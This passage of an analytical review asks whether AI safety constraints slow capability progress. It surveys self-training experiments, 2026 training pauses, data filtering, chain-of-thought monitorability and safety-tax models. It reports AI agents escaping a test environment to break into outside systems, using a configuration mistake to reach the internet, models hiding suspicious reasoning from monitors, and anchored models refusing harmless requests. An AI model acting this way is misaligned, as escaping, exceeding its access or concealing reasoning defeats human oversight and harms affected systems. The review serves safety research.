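| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |

The truthfulness answers broke rules 170 times, and 91 of these violations were made-up facts. Revision may also have helped less on these questions because a model cannot correct a made-up fact if it does not know the true one.

These results provide little evidence about a series of new models, because the experiment never changed Qwen3-8B's parameters. The model only revised its answers, which is local improvement. The software also scored each answer against a correct solution and used the score to write the next prompt, so some of the gain may come from hints that a model would not have on a new problem.

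The experiment also had no version without the safeguards, so nobody can tell from the results whether the safeguards lowered the final quality, raised it or made no difference. Sahoo and colleagues expect that a version without them would drift more and break more rules.

Another problem with the drift index is that it counts correcting a mistake as drift. If the first program is wrong and the correct one is twice as long, the length part of the structure measure gets its highest possible score. A strict limit on drift could therefore stop useful corrections.

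According to the paper's abstract, the amount of drift per unit of improvement rises in later cycles. The detailed results show a different pattern, in which the ratio of quality gained to drift started near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. The ratio counts all the gain and drift since the start, so it would also stay level if both had stopped changing. It does not show how much drift another unit of quality would bring.

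The ratios are doubtful. For truthfulness, an average gain of 0.026 divided by an average drift of 0.354 is about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60. Calculating the ratio for each task and then averaging could give a somewhat different result, but probably not one eight times as large.

It is also unclear how many tasks had finished improving. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% converged, but it gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, and its summary table lists 91.0%. It also reports results over 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 per task, even though the tasks that converged reportedly did so after about eight. If 27.5% is right, most answers were still changing at the limit, so the final scores don't show where the scores would have settled.

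### Successive rounds of safety training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) put the chatbot Alpaca-7B through three rounds of safety training that changed its parameters. In each round, they collected new human judgements of helpfulness and harm for the Lagrangian training. By the end, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2.5%, and people also rated the chatbot as more helpful.

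Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chatbot with human feedback. The third version scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, as measured by Meta's own reward models, but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the version just before it, and dealt with the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

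Safety and helpfulness can therefore rise together over several rounds, at least when a model starts out poor at both. Neither project repeated the rounds with training for helpfulness alone, so the results do not show whether that would have produced a more capable model.

More recent methods generate much of the safety training data automatically. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a model learns both to attack and to defend itself, and revisits past attempts that went badly. Revisiting them addresses a weakness similar to the one in Llama 2, which got worse at an older skill when it was trained on only the latest data.

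### Self-training with and without a constraint

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) report the experiment closest to a direct test. They trained small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on the models' own output, using Absolute Zero and another method. They trained each model for 500 steps under each of three conditions: no safety constraint, a penalty for answers that Safe RLHF's harm model classified as unsafe, and a "circuit anchor".

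The anchor acts on a model's internal activity. The researchers used a tool to break this activity into many separate features, and found that less than 2% of them make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. During self-training, a penalty kept the activity of these features close to what it was in the original model, while the rest could change freely.

Without a constraint, the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 96–99% to 70–75%. The penalty for unsafe answers prevented part of this drop but also reduced the gains in capability. With the anchor, the refusal rate stayed above 95% and the models gained about as much capability as without a constraint.

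The team also tested a larger model and a run ten times as long. Capability here is the average accuracy over several benchmarks:

| Gemma-2 model | No constraint: refusals | No constraint: capability | Anchor: refusals | Anchor: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 500 steps | 69.85% | 64.72% | 98.47% | 64.58% |
| 2 billion parameters, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 45.82% | 95.81% | 45.37% |

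After 5,000 steps, the anchored model was only 0.45 points less capable, which is evidence against a large loss that builds up with every training step. The poorer result with the penalty also suggests that how the developer enforces a constraint affects how much capability is lost, as it did for the simulated robots.

The benchmark scores, however, don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. On the Llama model, an anchor strong enough to keep refusals of harmful requests above 95% also led the model to refuse some harmless ones. Liu and colleagues report only that the refusal rate for harmless requests stayed below 18%. Users would notice these refusals much more than a half-point loss of accuracy.

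The paper's details also need checking. It gives the anchor's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports the same refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models. The long comparison covers one model and has no error range. The paper reports only the final scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell whether both versions had stopped improving or whether the gap was still growing.

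### Editing programs for twelve generations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, ran many more matched series by improving short programs instead of language models. Each program carried out requests that needed permission, such as writing to a file or acting with a user's consent. The programs started out correct but wasteful, for example checking the same permission repeatedly.

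A language model proposed two edits to a program in each of 12 generations, with instructions to make the program use fewer resources. The researchers repeated this from 288 matched starting points under different safety rules. A program counted as fully correct only if it did everything it was allowed to do and nothing else.

| Safety rule | Running cost saved | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end |
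|---|---|---|---|
| Partial tests, then full tests from generation 4 | 60.9% | 65 of 288 | 193 of 288 |
| The same tests, but every edit starts from the original program | 47.9% | 10 of 288 | 269 of 288 |
| A guard that blocks forbidden actions | 47.9% | 0 of 288 | 253 of 288 |
| Full tests from the start | 43.4% | 0 of 288 | 288 of 288 |

Measured improvement was 17.5 points lower with full testing, but part of that gap is not a real loss, because some of the cheaper programs saved money by skipping checks they needed. In the consent tasks, the series with partial tests had cut costs by 70.6% by generation 3, when only 15.3% of its programs were safe.

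Full testing from generation 4 did not repair most of the programs, and only a third were safe by the end. If the current program and both edits failed the tests, the system kept running the current one. A safety gate added late can therefore block new faults but leave an old one in place. A better rule is to switch back to an earlier program that passes, or to pause if there is none.

The starting point for each edit also mattered. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave three language models six generations to repair them. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original. Wolf and colleagues similarly avoided problems by restarting each round of chatbot training from the original model. In the table above, though, always going back to the original also meant smaller savings.

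A stronger editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided most of this trade-off. In a separate run, it kept every program correct and still cut the cost of the consent tasks by 75.8%. That is more than the unsafe programs saved, although the comparison is rough because the runs used different sets of starting programs. The safety requirement left room for large improvements that the weaker models failed to find, so their smaller savings under full testing were mostly due to their own limits as editors.

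Programs that passed every test could still become unsafe when the permission system changed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed this system after four generations, so that cancelling one permission could also cancel others that depended on it. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved, 22 then took forbidden actions. They had saved money by storing earlier permissions, which was safe only under the old system. The original programs checked permissions every time and stayed correct.

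Old test scores then made things worse in 22 of 48 longer series. The system kept choosing an unsafe program because it had scored high before the change, even though the archive always contained a correct one. Retesting the archive fixed all 22 series on the main tests, but three programs were still unsafe on a separate set of harder tests.

A developer has to pay for safety tests repeatedly, but the cost per use can be small if each version does enough work. When each new version did only one batch of work, full testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost of running and testing the programs was 62.8% of the original running cost, and with 10,000 batches it was 60.4%.

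### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained two matched series of language models, one with a safety constraint and one without, until both clearly stopped improving. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability than on whether constraints still hold. They recommend making copies of the same system, continuing to run them under different conditions with equal budgets, and counting the total cost separately.

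An experiment on safety constraints could work like this:

1. Start several series from the same model, and give each the same data and computing power for capability training in every cycle.
2. Apply the constraint in every cycle of one series and leave it out of another.
3. In a third series, as a control, replace the safety training with the same amount of training on harmless examples.
4. After every cycle, test capability, safety and refusals of harmless requests on questions that the training never uses. Record the date and the full cost.
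5. Continue until none of the series has improved for several cycles, then lift the constraint in a copy of the constrained series and keep training it.

If the constrained series eventually reaches the same level as the unconstrained one, the constraint only delayed or slowed improvement. If it settles lower but catches up after the researchers lift the constraint, the constraint was limiting improvement. If it stays behind even then, the constrained training has probably led to a state that is hard to leave, as happened with SafeOpt in the turbine example.

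The researchers would need to repeat each series several times, because small differences are hard to detect. If two models each answer about 45% of 1,000 test questions correctly and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of 0.45 points, like the one after 5,000 steps of anchored training, would be too small to detect. But if a constraint lowered the score by 0.45 points in every cycle and the losses added up, the gap after 20 cycles would be 9 points, which is easy to detect.

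They should also try more than one way of enforcing the same safety standard, since the harm penalty reduced the gains much more than the anchor did.

In Absolute Zero, the model writes its own problems, but the training method stays the same throughout. A test of recursive self-improvement would also need the latest model in each series to help redesign the training.

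## Do safety rules change which systems developers build?

Some recent decisions by AI companies show how safety rules affect development. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused part of its training and resumed it under new restrictions. Other measures apply to the model itself, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data or keeping its written reasoning readable.

### What restarted after the pauses

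OpenAI's first pause came after its models escaped an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Some projects were delayed longer than the official two-week pause. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. Many Astra workloads also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

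OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside estimates of $4–15 million, which cover only the computing power used to investigate the break-in.

The second pause began on September 20, after an agent practising search tasks used a configuration mistake to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

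OpenAI never restarted the run in which this happened. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, although the old run already penalised this kind of escape. The pause therefore probably changed the resulting model as well as delaying it. Without finishing the old run, nobody can check whether it would have produced a more capable model.

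On September 28, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). If developers keep rejecting such models, they may end up with less capable ones that give up sooner, or with ones that are just as persistent but better at recognising what they may not do.

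Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. But in November it announced its own delay of at least six weeks for its latest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

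News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, while a summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay in release. A company that delays only the release can still use the finished model to help build the next one, but a delay in training may also push back the next cycle.

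### Restrictions that stayed in place

When OpenAI restarted training in October, it stopped giving its frontier models access to the live internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that all reinforcement learning for these models now uses stored web pages, where they can still practise searching and browsing. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the restriction will stay until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access.

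OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching web skills. A stored page can't respond as a real website would, so models may get less practice at filling in forms or dealing with pages that change. OpenAI could provide some of this practice with simulated websites. If it lifted the restriction on live access, it could also train the missing skills on the live web, so the restriction seems mostly to delay those skills.

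Even if the live web were safe, OpenAI's researchers might still prefer the stored web for most training. It gives the same results each time, which makes it easier to repeat an experiment or score an answer. After several cycles, OpenAI would also have a large collection of tasks built for the stored web.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, and another before public release. In everyday use, a model can access the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The first review therefore affects how soon a new model can help with most of the company's work, including some of the work on the next model.

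日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's reasons for being especially strict during research. Models at that stage may not have finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than public use does. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematics problem.

These checks have to continue in every cycle. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a developer with a fixed amount of computing power monitored everything at that rate, 1/1.2, or about 83%, would be left for the models' own work. Turning off the monitors would free the rest immediately, but the developer would still lack the results of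 any experiments it had skipped.

The written safety arguments that OpenAI wants for each training run could be harder to make routine. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. A developer could reuse the format of an old safety case, but probably not all of its evidence.

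### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also decide to keep a model from learning about certain subjects, such as biological weapons, by filtering out text about them before pretraining. The developer intends the model to be worse at those subjects, but it may also fail to learn other things as a result.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

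The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a little fine-tuning can make it available again, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

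Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on questions about them from 33.7% to 30.8%, while its useful abilities stayed about the same. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). But even the unfiltered model did poorly on these questions, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that does well on them.

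Removing whole documents can also remove harmless material, such as the rest of a long article on the history of chemistry that contains one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other skills. Token filtering also worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

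Critics of filtering point out that the same biology can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. General benchmarks contain few questions that depend on the removed material, so they could miss a serious loss for a specialist. Filtering also offers little protection when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might regain much of what the filter removed.

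Lifting the rule would probably restore the ability, since the developer can keep the removed text and include it when pretraining the next model. This makes filtering easier to reverse for the original developer than for someone who has only the finished model. The loss could last longer if filtered models write much of the training data for later ones, because their text would have the same gaps. It would also delay any discoveries that a more knowledgeable model would have made in the meantime.

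In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues directed what a small model learned from text on a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters, which they could then delete. A developer could use the complete model for approved research and release the version without those parameters. The complete model would still need protection from theft and misuse. Filtering the subject out of the training data avoids that need because the dangerous version never exists.

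### Keeping written reasoning readable

Developers check a model's written chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. A model that writes that it plans to cheat on a test is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing about it. OpenAI now measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. It also requires these tests before staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, so readable reasoning is now part of a required safety check.

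Monitoring a model's written reasoning for safety discourages some ways of building models. If a developer penalises suspicious thoughts in that reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing what it does. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore have a reason not to train on its content, even if training would make it shorter or neater. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that new architectures might reason without words, and asked developers to consider this when choosing a design.

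In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how reasoning length and reinforcement learning affect how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. In one kind of test, they changed a task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether another model could tell from the reasoning how the change had affected the answer. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale they studied did not seem to make monitoring much harder.

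They also found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model could match the larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power in total. They called this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

If the smaller model costs a quarter as much per token but writes six times as many tokens, its answers cost 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 times as much, a tax of 50% by Leike's measure. These numbers are invented, and the real tax depends on the models and the task. More reasoning can also raise the smaller model's capability only so far, and insisting on that model would limit capability to that level.

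It is harder to estimate how much capability developers lose by avoiding wordless reasoning. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to pass lists of numbers instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. On a logic test that required planning, it answered 97.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for a version that reasoned in words. On school mathematics it did worse, at 34.1% compared with 42.9%. It used far fewer steps on both tests. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from these results which design would perform better in a leading model.

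Some critics doubt that readable reasoning is worth protecting, because it can leave out what led to an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Supporters can reply that a monitor is useful even if it catches only some bad behaviour, and that models may struggle to do long, difficult tasks without writing down the important steps. Neither argument settles how much capability a developer should give up to keep reasoning readable.

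### When a design becomes hard to leave

A developer could drop the requirement for readable reasoning in its next training run. But by then its monitors, tests and debugging tools would all be built for text, and its researchers would have spent years learning to improve models that reason in words. A design that doesn't reason in words would start with much less tooling and expertise to support it.

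The following example assumes that wordless reasoning is the better design in the long run, which nobody has shown. Both designs start at 10 points. Each cycle of work adds either 1 point to the readable design or 1.5 points to the wordless one, and work on one design doesn't carry over to the other. In the last column, a safety rule requires readable reasoning for ten cycles, and then the developer switches to the wordless design.

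| Cycle | Wordless from the start | Readable throughout | Readable, then wordless after cycle 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 20 before the switch, 10 after it |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| 30 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 55 |

The developer that switches stays exactly ten cycles behind the unconstrained series, so the rule has caused only a delay. But switching takes 20 cycles to become the better choice. A developer that plans only ten cycles ahead would expect 25 points from switching and 30 from staying, so it would keep the readable design. The rule would then have changed which later systems get built, even though it no longer applies. Competition could make such short-term planning more likely.

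The result depends heavily on how much work carries over from the readable design to the wordless one. If half of the 10 points gained on the readable design carried over, the wordless design would catch up after 10 cycles instead of 20. If all of them did, it would start level. Data, computing hardware and general training methods would probably carry over well, while tools for reading a chain of thought would not.

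AI research has gone through a similar delay before. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of their time. The main ideas behind deep neural networks existed decades before the networks became dominant, but researchers lacked suitable hardware until they began using graphics chips. The lack of hardware therefore delayed the networks' success for a long time but did not prevent it.

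A developer could make a later switch easier by running a small project on the other design while the rule is in force. For data filtering or offline training, it could do this in small models with little danger. For wordless reasoning, the project would have to develop the kind of system the rule is meant to prevent, so it would lose some of the safety the rule provides.

Developers may also keep reasoning readable without a rule requiring it. People can use readable reasoning to find mistakes, and a model can learn from text that another model has written, whereas it usually can't use another model's internal numbers if the two have different parameters. If these advantages outweigh the extra computing, the rule would not change what developers build.

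## Do safety costs compound from one AI generation to the next?

In the example of the two designs, a temporary safety rule left the developer ten cycles behind, and the gap stopped growing when the rule ended. A safety requirement that applies to every new model can set a developer back further. How much further depends largely on whether meeting it takes a growing, constant or shrinking share of the developer's effort.

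### Paying for alignment in every generation

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considered a future in which AI systems do the work of aligning their successors. Suppose this work would cost 1% of a new system's development budget if unaligned models did it. Even if aligned models needed 1,000% more computing power for the same work, it would cost only 11% of the budget (1% + 10%).

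A tax that large would ruin a commercial product. Leike thought even a 10% tax might drive customers away, because they can easily switch to a competitor. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safety measures and fewer users than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, though the products also differed in other ways. AI systems that do alignment research inside a company don't have to compete for customers, so their developer can accept a much higher tax.

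Alignment work takes 11% of the budget in every generation only if the performance tax stays roughly level. Leike warned that the taxes would compound if each generation's tax were much higher than the last. He gave no numbers, but if the cost of alignment work doubled each generation, for example, it would rise from 11% of the budget to 22%, 44% and 88%, and the fifth generation would need 176%.

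Leike also considered a single solution that would work for all later systems. Researchers would have to find it only once, so its cost could not compound. The question would then be whether humanity could raise enough money in time. For example, if the search cost $1 billion before tax, a hundredfold tax would raise the cost to $100 billion, which would be acceptable if $200 billion were available.

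### Safety tax functions

Builders can use the same fire-resistant materials in larger and larger buildings, but computer security needs new work whenever the underlying systems change. Many safety problems fall between these two cases. A safety tax function covers both kinds of problem by giving the safety investment needed at each level of a technology's capability, as a percentage of the investment in capability.

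Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, applied this idea to AI. The table shows three possible functions, with made-up numbers for total spending so far:

| Spent on capability | Safety needed: solved once | Safety needed: constant tax | Safety needed: tax with a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

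In the last column, a developer that always spends 10% on safety has enough at the beginning and end, but only a quarter of what it needs in the middle. It must then either accept more risk or hold back capability until its safety work catches up. The peak in needed safety spending therefore determines how hard the most dangerous period is to get through, and the long-run level determines how much the developer must keep spending permanently.

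Progress in most technologies does little to change people's ability to make them safe. Better solar power, in Cotton-Barratt's example, doesn't help anyone do research or sign treaties. AI might help with both. The required safety tax falls if AI automates safety research faster than capability research, and rises if it automates capability research first.

### Where the peak might be

Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. He is considering existential risks here, such as human extinction.

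He thinks that systems about as capable as people would struggle to cause such a catastrophe. They would need their own power base, or a secret research laboratory with enormous computing power. A system could try to steer a leading company's work from inside, but the company controls the hardware and can look for signs of it.

By the time AI is far more capable than people, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. Researchers may also have found designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision. People should understand the dangers better too, which would make it easier for developers to agree on burdensome precautions.

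AI may automate some fields of research before others. Capability research could easily come first, because good tests of capability are easier to design than good tests of safety. Recognising a safer direction for research may also take a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't need.

In the comments, Will Aldred questioned whether superintelligent systems would have that judgement. He gave a 30–40% chance that, without special effort from their developers, even systems trying to do what people wanted would be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe. AI systems at the time did much worse on questions without clear right answers. If this weakness persists, the safety tax could stay high well past moderate superintelligence.

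Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet. Developers could train this skill on small problems whose answers they already know. He also accepted that a new type of AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete, which might create another peak.

The events of 2026 only partly fit his view of the early period. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was far from an existential catastrophe, but the company's monitoring already adds an estimated 20% to the computing power its monitored models use. Developers may therefore have to accept substantial overhead to prevent lesser harms before the existential risk is high.

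### A constant share of effort

A simple model can show how a constant safety tax affects progress when AI helps to build better AI. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

dA/dt = k × s × A^φ

Here A is capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the basic pace, and s is the share of effort left for capability after safety work. The exponent φ combines how much gains in capability help research with how much harder further improvements become to find. When φ is 0, the two effects cancel out and the pace is steady. When φ is 1, doubling capability doubles the pace, and when φ is above 1, it more than doubles it.

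For a developer working alone, lowering s to a constant share only delays progress. Reaching any level takes 1/s times as long, whatever the value of φ. With s = 0.9, that is about 1.11 times as long, so the developer needs ten years to get as far as it would have got in nine with s = 1.

Comparing two developers on the same date gives a different impression. Suppose both start at A = 1 with k = 0.25 per year, and the more careful one spends 10% of its effort on safety. The table shows its capability as a percentage of the other developer's:

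| φ | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 7.9 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 84% |
| 1 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 35% | 1.3% | Past takeoff |

When φ is below 1, the ratio settles at s^(1/(1−φ)), which is 0.9², or 81%, for φ = 0.5. When φ is exactly 1, the ratio keeps falling towards zero. When φ is 1.5, the faster developer's capability becomes infinite in year 8. No real system could do that, because it would hit limits that the model leaves out, but the formula does describe explosive growth, often called a takeoff. The careful developer has reached only 100 by then, and its own takeoff comes less than 11 months later.

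Spending 10% of its effort on safety can delay a lone developer by less than a year, but the same share can still determine who wins a race. A head start can offset the delay. If the careful developer begins a year earlier, it can spend 11% of its effort on safety and reach takeoff at the same time as its rival. With a six-month head start, it can spend only about 6%.

In the model, losing a share of capability each cycle also slows growth more than losing the same share of effort. In the earlier 20-cycle example, where capability grew by 10% a cycle before any loss, losing 5% of capability each cycle slows growth as much as giving up 54% of all effort would.

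### A rising or temporary share

If safety takes a larger share of a developer's effort every year, it can permanently limit capability instead of only delaying it. Suppose a developer keeps 90% of its effort for capability in the first year, 81% in the second, 72.9% in the third and so on. However long the developer continues, these shares add up to less than 9 years of unconstrained work, so it can never pass the level that an unconstrained developer reaches in year 9.

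In the example with φ = 1.5, takeoff requires 8 years of unconstrained work, so the developer still reaches takeoff, but only after almost 21 years. If the shares had added up to 7 years instead, the developer would never have reached it.

A safety tax that peaks and then disappears causes a fixed delay. For example, a developer that spends half its effort on safety for two years is delayed by one year. If φ is above 1, research speeds up over time, so the same delay puts a developer further behind its rivals when it happens later. A tax that peaks at moderate superintelligence would therefore come at a bad time for a developer in a race.

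### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

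The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic has a risk threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model series crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models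 had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brings forward the predictions of the *AI 2027* forecasters. It calculates from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the rapid-progress scenario in *AI 2027*. The forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Strict safety constraints could be such a slowdown.

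Google's evidence suggests a smaller effect. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for any AI help with designing, training or debugging later models. Such help could matter a great deal to researchers without clearly changing the overall pace of research.

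OpenAI's agents are still far from being able to improve AI systems without human help. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they completed unaided doubled between March and October but remained below half. According to the company's September figures, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

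Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the faster forecasts. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggested that the leading models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, while real research is messier.

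His comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which could be ahead of the other two. The results can also be compatible within one company, because AI can speed up research without reliably finishing long tasks alone. A researcher who gets quick help with many small problems can run more experiments while still making all the important decisions.

### Do the returns diminish?

None of these figures is an estimate of φ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That makes a very low φ less likely, but doesn't show that φ is above 1. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

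The answer also depends on how researchers measure capability. Suppose AI alone has doubled the pace of progress. If capability has risen fourfold over the same period, φ is 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. If it has risen by 50%, φ is about 1.7. A benchmark index has no natural unit, so researchers can't use it to determine which value is right. Growth in staff and computing power also raises k, which can look like a higher φ.

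Future returns may be lower because some parts of research are harder to speed up. Suppose agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half no faster than before. Research would go twice as fast, and better agents could not speed it up further until they took over some of the remaining half. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says computing power may become a tighter limit.

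### When safety work becomes the bottleneck

Safety work could be one of those tasks. Suppose a cycle takes nine weeks of research and one week of safety review by people. If AI makes the research nine times as fast, the cycle takes two weeks, and the review's share rises from 10% to 50% even though the review is no harder. Faster research can shorten the cycle further, but never to less than a week, so the review now limits the pace of progress.

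Safety costs could plausibly grow this way over several generations, even if safety training stopped reducing models' skills. The obvious remedy is to automate safety work as well. If the review in the example also became nine times as fast, it would again take 10% of each cycle. OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and build defences against dangerous agents.

Leike's argument suggests that developers could use well-aligned models for alignment work even if those models are inefficient. But he noted that if alignment work fell behind capability, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very difficult to coordinate. OpenAI also says it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

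An automated reviewer that shares a fault with the model it reviews may approve that model quickly and pass the fault to the next generation. Checking the reviewer adds work, and people may have to do some of it. Automation therefore lowers the share of resources that goes to safety only to the extent that developers have good reason to trust the reviewer.

### Saving costly safeguards for risky tasks

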